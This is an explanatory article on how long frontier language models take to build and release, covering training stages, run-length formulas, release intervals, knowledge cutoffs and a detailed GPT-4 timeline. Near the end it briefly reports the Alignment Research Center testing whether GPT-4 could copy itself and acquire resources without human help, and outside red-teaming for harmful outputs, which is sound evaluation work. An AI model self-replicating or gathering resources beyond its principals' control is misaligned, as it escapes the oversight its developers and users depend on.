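# Time between frontier model generations and how that time is spent

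## The stages of building a frontier model and how they overlap

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. The leading developers release their largest models in numbered series, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. The time between whole-number versions has ranged from a few months to almost three years. Developers spend that time on construction, computation and testing, and sometimes a finished model sits unreleased for part of it. Because developers work on several models at once, the time between two releases is a poor guide to how long either model took to build.

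### Generations, point releases and base models

A generation is a model or family of models that its developer presents as a new whole-number version, such as GPT-4 or Claude 4. A point release, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, comes out between generations. Both terms reflect how developers name their models. The base model is the network at the end of pretraining, the long training run in which it learns to predict the next token of a very large dataset. A base model can continue a text but does not yet follow instructions. A point release may use an old base model or a new one, and readers cannot tell which from the version number.

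Llama 3 shows that a model's release name may not match its generation. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) dates the release of the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to April 2024 and the Llama 3.1 family to July. The generation's largest base model, with 405 billion parameters, came out only in July, so it was released as Llama 3.1. In a late-2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Anthropic's chief executive said naming schemes break down because some models in a family take much longer to train than others, and because a team that has improved its pretraining can quickly make a better model of the same size and shape as the old one.

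### The five stages

Cluster build-out comes first. A cluster is a set of specialised chips, usually GPUs, wired together so that they can work on one training run. Build-out covers the site, the power supply, the chips, the network between them and the acceptance tests. Developers need to decide only the model's scale before they begin, so build-out can start years ahead. Sometimes it has to start that early because new power stations take three to five years to plan, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI.

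The stage continues after the chips are delivered. The AI company Reflection documented its work in unusual detail in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its engineers put every new or repaired server through a stress test of 2 to 2.5 hours, tested whole racks, and repeated small training runs on new hardware to check for corrupted results. While moving to a new chip generation, they found an error in the software for one of the model's core operations. They chose a different design for that part of the network, which also let experiments resume sooner.

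Data preparation means collecting text, discarding much of it and deciding the proportions of the rest. It can begin while the cluster is still being built, since steps such as de-duplication run on ordinary processors. For Beam, Reflection started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. After filtering further and adding code and scanned documents, it had 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, which it increased to 23.8 trillion by repeating the more valuable parts.

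Choosing the proportions does take AI chips. For Llama 3, Meta trained several small models on a candidate mixture, used them to predict how a large model would perform, repeated this for other mixtures, and then trained a bigger model on the best candidate as a check. Work of this kind accounts for a large part of spending on research computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the estimates are 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

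Pretraining can start once a lab has a working cluster large enough for the run, a dataset, and a settled recipe for the network and its training. Reflection compiled its whole dataset in the exact order of training and checked it before committing any chips. It tested each recipe change on a series of small models, ranging from 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those used to process a given token), and rehearsed the launch at reduced scale. Some data work still continued after the run began. Reflection used a procedure called "tail-patching" to add newly arrived data to the rest of the run, and relaunched the run this way for the last fifth of the steps.

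Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. Two shorter segments of 69 and 25 hours followed, on more specialised and longer texts, which Reflection calls midtraining. Meta also added a segment so that Llama 3 could handle longer texts, and calls it continued pretraining. These segments still train the model to predict the next token, so their time belongs with pretraining.

Post-training turns the base model into a product. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 in several rounds, using example answers and human preferences between answers. At Reflection, most of the effort went into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. This took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs and used more than twice as much chip time as pretraining.

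Post-training needs a base model, but a good deal of the work can be done before the final one exists. Reflection used post-training to get feedback on trial versions of its pretraining recipe. It also trained an "alignment teacher", a specialised model whose handling of harmful requests it later merged into Beam. It used the same set-up to train the teacher at 100 billion parameters and at the full 501 billion.

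Developers need to run safety tests on a model close to the one they will release, because further training can change its behaviour in unintended ways. Amodei's example was that training a model to say "certainly" less often ends up changing a hundred other things. He described trials with early customers, internal tests for catastrophic risks, and outside tests by the American and British AI safety institutes and other specialists. Developers then have to get the model running properly for customers. Poor or alarming test results can send a model back for more work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed parts of the development and release of its model Astra for several weeks while it strengthened protections against cyberattacks by users or by the model itself.

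### How long a training run takes

For pretraining, the time follows from four quantities:

$$T = \frac{C}{n \times p \times u}$$

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the whole run, *n* is the number of chips, *p* is the theoretical peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and *u* is the utilization, the share of that peak the run achieves. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use the same relation in reverse, to estimate a model's compute from its training time.

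Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 13 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, on 100,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, with 40% utilization:

$$T = \frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 1.25 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 145\ \text{days}$$

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods, gives 30 to 50% as the usual range of utilization for large runs. The example run takes 193 days at 30% and 116 days at 50%. The peak speed also depends on the number format. For the H800, a common chip, Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit ones. A developer can offset a larger *C* with more chips or more time, though Epoch AI sees economic reasons against runs longer than about nine months.

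Beam's training run can be used to check the formula. A standard approximation for *C* is six times the active parameters times the training tokens, which for 23.4 billion parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 6,144 chips, the peak speed that Reflection uses (2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip) and its steady utilization of 21%, the run should have taken 13 days, but it took 21.9. The job needed 103 recoveries, and after a typical restart it took about an hour to get the chips back near full speed. Other work occupied the cluster for 1.7 days. Only 77% of the calendar time went into steps that stayed in the final run, and utilization over the whole period was about 13%. An estimate from steady-state utilization is therefore a lower bound on the calendar time. Beam was also a small run by frontier standards, with less than a tenth of the compute of Llama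 3.1 405B.

The formula is less useful for reinforcement learning. The model spends most of such a run generating attempts, which uses the chips inefficiently; Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5 to 20%. The formula also needs a value for *C*, which isn't fixed for these runs. Reflection found that Beam's capabilities showed no sign of plateauing as it added compute, so the developer has to choose when to stop.

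### Development time and release interval

Development time runs from the start of work on a model to its release. The release interval is the time between two successive releases by the same developer. Suppose the cluster already exists and data preparation takes four months, pretraining three, post-training two and safety testing one. If a single team does all four in turn, its development time and release interval are both ten months.

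If each stage has its own team and compute, the data team can start on the second model as soon as it hands over the data for the first.

| | Data | Pretraining | Post-training | Testing and release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | months 1–4 | months 5–7 | months 8–9 | month 10 |
| Second model | months 5–8 | months 9–11 | months 12–13 | month 14 |
| Third model | months 9–12 | months 13–15 | months 16–17 | month 18 |

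A new model now comes out every four months, the length of the longest stage, though each still takes ten months to develop. On average, two and a half models are in progress at any time. If post-training shrinks from two months to one, development time falls to nine months, but the release interval stays at four. To release every three months, the company needs a second data team so that work on a new dataset can start every three months. Pretraining then limits how often models can be released.

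The interval between models depends heavily on the assumption that pretraining and post-training have separate compute. If they have to take turns on one cluster, each model occupies it for five months, and adding staff cannot bring the interval below that.

Real companies fall between these cases. Amodei compared Anthropic's teams to runners who each improve their own segment of a relay race, with all the improvements going into the next model together. OpenAI's work on successive versions of Astra overlapped in August 2026. While preparing Astra for release, the company was also holding back large reinforcement learning runs for future versions. It restarted the largest on August 28, four days before announcing that Astra would be available soon.

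### The binding stage

A stage is binding if shortening it would have made the model's release earlier. When stages follow each other without a gap, every stage is binding. The term becomes useful when stages overlap, because then some of them may not be binding.

Suppose a company takes 18 months to build a cluster and finishes in June. Its data team needs only four months but finishes in August, and pretraining starts then. The data work therefore determines the release date, even though the cluster took more than four times as long. If the data team had been two months faster, the model would have come out two months earlier. Building the cluster two months faster would not have changed the release date, because the chips would have sat idle for those extra two months.

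So the length of a stage is weak evidence about what determined the launch date. Idle time is better evidence, such as when a finished cluster has no run on it, a base model has no post-training under way, or a tested model has not been launched. The length of the reinforcement learning stage is harder to interpret because a developer can stop it early and accept a weaker model, so a launch date fixed for commercial reasons may determine how long the stage lasts.

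### What outsiders can date, and how well

Developers publish few dates for when each stage starts and ends. Here, a duration is "documented" if the developer has published it, "reported" if it comes from press accounts, and "inferred" if someone has calculated it from other facts.

Technical reports are the best source. Reflection gives the length of its pretraining run to a tenth of a day, along with the chip count and the time lost to failures. Developers of the largest models rarely publish such detail, and a run's duration alone does not show when it began. System cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its capabilities and safety tests, give good detail on which tests took place but less on when.

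Company statements about the past can be precise, like OpenAI's date of August 28, but the company chooses which stages to mention. Statements about plans are much less reliable. In late 2024 Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the plan was still to have a Claude 3.5 Opus. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* pointed out that Anthropic had first planned the model for that year and no longer gave a date.

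Sometimes the only available figures come from press leaks. Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4 is based on second-hand reporting of the run's length and hardware, and the institute grades it "Speculative", which allows for an error of up to a factor of 31 in either direction. Using that estimate in the formula to calculate how long GPT-4 trained only gives back the leaked duration.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, so data collection can't have ended before then. Meta's data for Llama 3 run to the end of 2023, and the 405B model came out on July 23, 2024, so data collection ended at most about seven months before release. A developer can add newer text during pretraining, so the cutoff doesn't show when pretraining started.

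When MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026, they disclosed their spending on research computing in filings that carry legal weight, but they broke it down by reporting period, not by model. To match this spending to particular models, Denain and Wu had to assume that it precedes a release by one quarter.

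## Release intervals and knowledge cutoffs of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama

Release dates are the easiest part of a model's history to check, because developers announce them. OpenAI took 33.5 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and about 13 to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Recent generations of Claude, Gemini and Llama have come 10 to 15 months apart. These companies now also release improved models every few weeks between generations, so any figure for the time between models depends on which releases it includes.

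### Whole-number generations

Each date below is the day or month in which the developer first announced a model of that generation.

| Generation | First announced | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 28, 2020 | |
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 28.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 12.9 |
| Claude 1 | March 14, 2023 | |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | about 4 |
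| Claude 3 | March 4, 2024 | about 8 |
| Claude 4 | May 22, 2025 | 14.6 |
| Claude 5 (Fable 5) | June 9, 2026 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 1 | December 2023 | |
| Gemini 2 | December 2024 | about 12 |
| Gemini 3 | November 18, 2025 | about 11 |
| Gemini 4 (Argon) | September 30, 2026 | 10.4 |
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | about 5 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | about 9 |
| Llama 4 | April 5, 2025 | about 12 |
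| Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | 12.1 |

Most of the exact dates come from Epoch AI's list of models. That list dates Claude 3 Opus to February 29, 2024, the date stamp in the model's identifier, but Anthropic announced the model on March 4. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) gives the first Claude the same release date as GPT-4. It also gives 29 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which doesn't fit Epoch AI's dates and is close to the interval between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Where the table has only a month, the interval could be off by a few weeks.

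OpenAI's interval between generations has shrunk, mostly in the latest release. Anthropic's and Meta's intervals have grown. Each company released its second generation within about five months of the first, but later took a year or more between generations. All four developers' intervals are now near twelve months, though this may be coincidence because there are only three or four intervals for each.

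These figures change slightly depending on which dates are used. The GPT-3 date is when the research was published, not when a product was released. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days". Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity defenders and early testers. Gulf News' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon AI model for developers, businesses* (2026) dates general access to October 13. Using that date lengthens the last Gemini interval from 10.4 months to 10.8.

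The interval depends more on which model in each generation is counted. Anthropic opened its fifth generation with Fable 5, from a tier above Opus, and didn't release Opus 5 until July 24, 2026. That was 14.1 months after Opus 4, six weeks longer than the table's figure. Llama 4 came twelve months after the first Llama 3 models but only about eight months after the largest Llama 3 model.

Listing Muse Spark as the next generation after Llama in the table's last row is a judgement, since Meta has not released a Llama 5. It is based on Hindustan Times' *Meta unveils Muse media generation models, and signals shift to proprietary AI*, which describes the Muse family as the expected replacement for Llama. Meta's own naming starts over with Muse. When the company launched Muse Wonder on October 12, 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called Muse Spark "our first family of models", according to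 Newsbricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026). He described Muse Wonder as a much larger and more advanced class. If Muse Wonder counts as a separate generation, Meta's latest interval is six months.

### Point releases

OpenAI released six numbered versions between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra:

- GPT-5.1 on November 13, 2025
- GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025
- GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026
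- GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026
- GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026
- GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026

The seven release intervals from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra averaged 56 days. The shortest were 28 days, and the longest, just after GPT-5, was 98 days. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 on November 17, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

Segreto made a wider count, covering 67 "flagship" text and reasoning models from seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. Several models launched by one company on the same day count once. The average gap at the two leading companies roughly halved from 2024 to 2025, and fell again in the part of 2026 that the count covers:

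| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 103 days | 52 days | 35 days |
| Anthropic | 116 days | 55 days | 29 days |

Anthropic's last two figures are easy to reproduce. Epoch AI's dates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 run from February 24 to November 24, 2025, with an average gap of 55 days. The average gap between Anthropic's next six launches, from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to Sonnet 5 at the end of June, is 29 days. Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in its series, apparently counts as a "flagship" here, because leaving it out raises the 2025 average to 68 days.

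Segreto's 35-day average for OpenAI in 2026 is harder to match. GPT-5.3 Codex, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 came out 51 days apart on average, so Segreto's figure probably includes launches without a new version number. Segreto also writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since Llama 4, which overlooks Muse Spark. The direction of the trend is reliable enough, but the exact averages depend on a list that has some odd entries and is missing at least one release.

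The interval between Anthropic's model generations depends heavily on what counts as a generation. Opus 4 and Opus 5 came out 428 days apart. Counting every Opus version in that period gives six intervals averaging 71 days, and counting every launch of a generally available Claude model gives eleven averaging 39 days.

Counting releases from all companies together shortens the interval further. Across the seven developers Segreto covers, the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026, largely because more companies were releasing models. Segreto argues that gaps within individual companies also shrank partly because of a one-time change, when developers stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship. Releasing the same improvements in smaller portions shortens the time between releases but not the time spent developing them.

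### How often the best model changes

A count of releases gives a minor update the same weight as a major one. Epoch AI counts only models that score higher than every earlier model on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 leaders between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the 16 leads that had ended by the release of GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, 2026 averaged 49 days.

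GPT-4 led for a year, far longer than any later model. OpenAI's o1 led for 98 days, o1-mini for 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 84. Because the lead passes between companies, seven weeks is not the release interval of any one company.

Epoch AI counts any rise in the top estimated score as a change of leader. GPT-5 led for 61 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 to GPT-5's 150.0. The uncertainty range on each score spans nine points or more. If Epoch AI required a statistically significant difference, several leads would be somewhat longer. The scores also shift slightly as Epoch AI adds benchmarks and models, so the retrospective ranking may differ from how the models ranked on the day of release.

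### What a version number shows

On the same index, Claude Opus 4 scores 143.1, Opus 4.8 scores 158.3 and Fable 5 scores 161.0, so roughly 85% of the gain from the start of Claude 4 to the start of Claude 5 had already reached customers in point releases. Fable 5 also did not take the lead in Epoch AI's record from GPT-5.5 Pro, a point release that scores 161.3, though the difference is far too small to say which model was better.

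Even within one company, a higher version number doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and it beat Opus 5.5, which belongs to a different tier, on nearly every test Anthropic ran, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Mythos 5.2, launched the same day, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, so a count of product names would include that model twice.

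Google made its top model larger when it moved to Gemini 4. Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) cites a company spokesperson as saying that Gemini 4 Argon is larger than Google's previous advanced models, which were named "Pro". Google had planned to release a Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 but dropped it. Google previewed Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 and opened it to the public on November 10, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). Both steps came exactly four weeks after the same step for Argon. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* describes Carbon as the more advanced of the two, but Google kept the number 4.

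OpenAI can use one version number for several models. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents a top model and a cheaper one. It compares the new Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol but the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so the two lines reached 6.2 from different versions. Six days later, OpenAI added a third model to ChatGPT's ordinary chat, adapted from Sol for conversation and called simply GPT-6.2, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026).

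Version numbers are still somewhat informative. A company has reason to save a new whole number for a model that customers will notice, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 were both large steps. But the company chooses which models get one, and it considers customers and competitors when it does.

### Knowledge cutoffs and release dates

A model's knowledge cutoff is slightly better evidence of when it was trained than its version number. *How Stale Is Your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) covers 20 models, using release dates and cutoffs from the developers' documentation, last checked on September 16, 2026. Developers had published cutoffs for only ten of the 20. The table below shows the eight from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, leaving out a smaller version of GPT-5.6 with the same dates, and adds Llama 3.1 405B. Where a developer gives only the month of a cutoff, the gap between cutoff and release is measured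 from the last day of that month, so it is a minimum.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Released | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | end of 2023 | July 23, 2024 | 6.7 |
| Llama 4 | August 2024 | April 5, 2025 | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | October 15, 2025 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | June 30, 2026 | 4.9 |
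| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 24, 2026 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4.1 |

The gap between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release can be much longer than the time from the end of pretraining to release, because the cutoff marks the end of the data and the pretraining run may end long afterwards. Suppose a developer stops collecting text on January 31, pretrains from March 1 to May 31, and releases the model on July 31. The gap is six months, although pretraining finished only two months before release.

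Suppose the developer adds documents from April to the last part of the same run, much as Reflection did with Beam. The cutoff moves to April and the gap halves to three months, with no change to the training schedule. If the developer then does more post-training on the same base model, without newer text, and releases that model the following January, the cutoff is still April and the gap is nine months. A gap can grow because training took long, because the developer delayed releasing a finished model, or because the developer reused an old base model.

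Gemini 3.1 Pro has by far the longest gap between cutoff and release, and a year is too long for one training run alone to explain. For Opus 5, Anthropic had at most 84 days between the cutoff and the release, counting from May 1. Beam, a small model, needed about 54 days for all its training stages, before any safety testing. Anthropic hasn't published the compute for Opus 5, but if it was a large run by frontier standards, the newest text was probably added after most of the pretraining.

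### Testing what the models know

Published cutoffs are the developers' own claims, and half of the models Jozefiak covers have none. In September 2026 an independent blogger tried to measure cutoffs by questioning the models through the developers' paid APIs. All the results are inferred, and the blogger warned that some could be completely wrong because there is little public information to check them against.

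In the main test, the blogger took dated facts from Wikipedia pages such as "2025 in the United States" and asked every model what had happened on a given day, with eight answers to choose from. Random guessing gives an error rate of seven in eight. Plotting the error rate against the date of the event shows roughly when a model's knowledge ends, which the blogger called its effective cutoff.

Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards all had an effective cutoff around late December 2025, and the blogger concluded that they came from a single pretraining run. GPT-5.6's effective cutoff was around late February 2026, later than GPT-5.5's, which suggested that it had a new base model. If both inferences are right, Anthropic moved from Claude 4 to Claude 5 without a new base model, and OpenAI introduced one in the middle of the GPT-5 series.

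The quiz seems able to find where a model's training data ends. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 is within two weeks of OpenAI's published cutoff of February 16, and its estimate for Sonnet 5 is close to the published January 2026. It is harder to tell whether two models share a base, because a developer could train two networks of different sizes on one dataset, and their errors would begin to rise at the same date. Identical cutoffs are therefore only weak evidence of a shared training run, though different cutoffs are fairly good evidence of different training data. The blogger also had to assume that pretraining finished close to the last date in the data, and allowed that the estimates could all be off by some fixed amount, such as a month.

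GPT-5.6 Luna, a small version of the model, unexpectedly gave a few correct answers about events after its training. The blogger attributed this to a high error rate at every date, caused by Luna's low reasoning-effort setting. With errors that common, a few answers about later events could easily be correct by chance.

The Opus 5 result is more puzzling. Anthropic gives the model's cutoff as May 2026, yet it did no better on the quiz than the earlier models with a January cutoff. The blogger tried other kinds of questions to check whether the quiz was at fault, including questions about software package version numbers, which are unrelated to news, and got the same result.

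A second test offers a possible explanation. The blogger asked each model for today's date, and the answers mostly followed the order of the effective cutoffs. Within some groups, though, models with the same factual knowledge gave different dates. Opus 4.7 gave the earliest date in its group, Sonnet 5 a later one, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 later ones still. GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions showed the same pattern. The blogger thought that the facts come from pretraining, while post-training on more recent material shifts the model's estimate of the current date. If so, Opus 5 could have been trained on some text from May 2026, but not enough to learn what happened that spring. The small models' earlier dates may come from distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger and sometimes older one.

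A developer could influence this test more easily than the quiz. A reader of the blog asked whether companies might train models to conceal their cutoffs. Training a model to give a particular date would be simple, but removing its knowledge of several months of events would take much more work.

The blogger also asked each model which model it was. OpenAI's models answered with the names of earlier OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while Anthropic's tended to answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet or, in later releases, Sonnet 4.5. The blogger inferred that both companies train on conversations with their older models, either directly or through copies on the web. This test is the weakest of the three for dating a training run because old conversations stay in circulation for years. For example, Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, regularly identified itself as GPT-4.

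## GPT-4: about three months of pretraining and seven months to release

GPT-4 shaped expectations about how long a new generation takes more than any other model did. OpenAI released it on March 14, 2023, 33.5 months after GPT-3. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT up to GPT-4 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, a pattern that OpenAI broke with GPT-5. If a leaked estimate is right, pretraining GPT-4 took only about three months. OpenAI then worked on the model for about seven more months before releasing it, so most of the 33.5 months passed before the training run started.

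| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 28, 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 | documented |
| about March 2021 | Work starts on new training software and a new supercomputer | documented, roughly |
| September 2021 | Most of GPT-4's training data end | documented |
| about March 2022 | OpenAI trains GPT-3.5 as a test run | documented, roughly |
| late April to early June 2022 | GPT-4's pretraining starts | inferred from the leak |
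| August 2022 | Training ends and OpenAI starts recruiting outside testers | documented |
| March 10, 2023 | OpenAI tests the launch version internally | documented |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | documented |

### Preparing for the run

In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that over the previous two years it had rebuilt all of its deep learning software and, with Microsoft's cloud business Azure, designed a supercomputer for its own work. A year before the launch, it had trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of the new system, and had found and fixed some bugs as a result. "Two years" and "a year" are round figures, so the dates in the table could be off by a few months. The dates also leave about ten months after GPT-3 with no known work on GPT-4.

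OpenAI couldn't tune a model of this size by trial and error, so it needed methods that would work at full scale the first time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how it trained smaller models in the same way, with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted a curve to the results:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here *L* is a model's final error in predicting the next token and *C* is its training compute. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* come from the small models, and *c* is the error that would remain however much compute OpenAI used. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI used the curve to accurately predict the final error.

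Small models like these can be trained before a supercomputer is finished. At the same utilization, a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute would take about a day to train on a tenth of the cluster. OpenAI could therefore have developed its methods before most of the chips arrived, though it hasn't published the delivery dates.

Data collection probably didn't delay the run. Most of GPT-4's data end in September 2021, seven or eight months before the inferred start of pretraining. OpenAI still had to filter the data, for example by removing erotic text, and it gives no dates for that work. It may also have reused a dataset assembled for the GPT-3.5 test run. GPT-4 came out 17.5 months after its knowledge cutoff, a longer gap than for any of the later models compared above.

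### The leaked training run

OpenAI kept GPT-4's hardware and training compute secret, citing competition and safety. The usual figures come from *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, which Patel and Wong (2023) wrote for the research firm SemiAnalysis, drawing on what they describe as "many sources". SemiAnalysis sold the full report to subscribers, but the details soon leaked on Twitter and Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). *GPT-4 Tokens*, an online copy of the leaked text, puts training compute at about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36% utilization.

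The run-length formula can check whether these numbers fit together. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 34% utilization:

$$T = \frac{2.15 \times 10^{25}}{25{,}000 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 0.34} \approx 8.1 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 94\ \text{days}$$

The result is 100 days at 32% utilization and 89 days at 36%. With a rounder estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the range is 82 to 93 days. The leaked numbers are consistent with each other, but this is weak support for the leak because someone may have calculated one of them from the others. Later articles that repeat the 90 to 100 days add no independent evidence.

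For Beam, the formula gave only a lower bound, because the utilization figure left out time lost to failures. The leaked text attributes GPT-4's low utilization partly to failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. The GPT-4 figure therefore seems to account for at least some of the lost time, which should bring the estimate closer to the calendar length of the run.

OpenAI's own dates offer a more independent check. If it trained GPT-3.5 around March 2022 and finished GPT-4 in August, it had about five months to fix the bugs and complete the larger run, so a three-month run fits. With half as many chips, the same run would have taken more than six months, which would fit only if OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 much earlier than it suggests.

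OpenAI called the training run "unprecedentedly stable", at least by its own standards, while the leaked text describes "an absurd number of failures". Both could be true, because OpenAI was talking about how predictably the model improved, and hardware failures need not affect that if the run resumes from a recent saved copy of the model. But OpenAI also had reason to present the run favourably, and the leak's sources are anonymous.

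A run of this size took about three months on the hardware OpenAI had in 2022. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs a month, running them in parallel.

### From August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI says that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. This must mean pretraining, since OpenAI kept fine-tuning the model for months afterwards. It also says it had been working on GPT-4 and its deployment plan "since early August", which suggests that pretraining ended near the start of the month. The release came 6.4 to 7.4 months later, depending on the day in August that pretraining ended.

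During that time OpenAI trained the base model to answer questions reliably. It fine-tuned GPT-4 on example answers, trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used those predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. The resulting model still gave harmful answers to some requests and refused some harmless ones. OpenAI then had GPT-4 grade its own refusals against written rules, and used the grades as an extra reward. It also had GPT-4 find and correct false statements in its own answers to produce more training examples. OpenAI could do little of this before it had a working version of GPT-4.

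OpenAI must have done some of this work in the last three and a half months before GPT-4's release. It trained the model partly on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, and it didn't release ChatGPT until November 30, 2022.

Outside testing took place alongside post-training. In August OpenAI began recruiting experts for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity and law. They found it hard to get useful results from the base model, so OpenAI gave them a version already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and then versions with more protections. OpenAI used their findings in further training. For example, it collected extra data to teach GPT-4 to refuse requests for help making dangerous chemicals.

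The Alignment Research Center, one of the testers, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It found the versions it tested ineffective at this, but it never had access to the final model, which was better at solving problems and could process more text at once. So OpenAI was still making the model more capable, as well as safer, after outside testing had begun.

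OpenAI's staff also built automatic tests to compare successive versions for harmful content. They ran adversarial tests on the launch version on March 10, four days before its release, after testing several similar versions.

The dates of the product work are the hardest to establish. The technical report credits teams for running the model efficiently, building the website and developer interface, keeping the service reliable, monitoring misuse and working with launch partners, but it doesn't give their schedules. Some of the product was still unfinished in March, when OpenAI was testing image input with a single partner, had a waiting list for developers, and expected to be "severely capacity constrained" when serving ChatGPT subscribers.

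OpenAI's documents don't separate these activities. The launch post describes six months of "iteratively aligning" GPT-4, while the system card describes six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. These are probably the same six months, but OpenAI gives no start or end date for either. OpenAI used the same reinforcement learning process to make the model more helpful and less harmful, so the time can't easily be divided between the two. The documents also don't show how much product work OpenAI did alongside this work. The whole period may have lasted a few weeks longer than six months, and the documents don't show what happened in those weeks.

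### How the interval divides

GPT-4 came 1,020 days after GPT-3. The ranges below allow for a pretraining run of 90 to 100 days that ended any time in August 2022.

| Period | Days | Share of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to the start of GPT-4's pretraining | 695–735 | 68–72% |
| Pretraining | 90–100 | 9–10% |
| End of training to release | 195–225 | 19–22% |

The time from the end of training to release was therefore about 2 to 2.5 times as long as the training run. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4 twice as fast and changed nothing else, the model would have come out about seven weeks earlier.

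If GPT-4's development began with the new software and supercomputer around March 2021, it took about two years, and pretraining took up 13% of that time.

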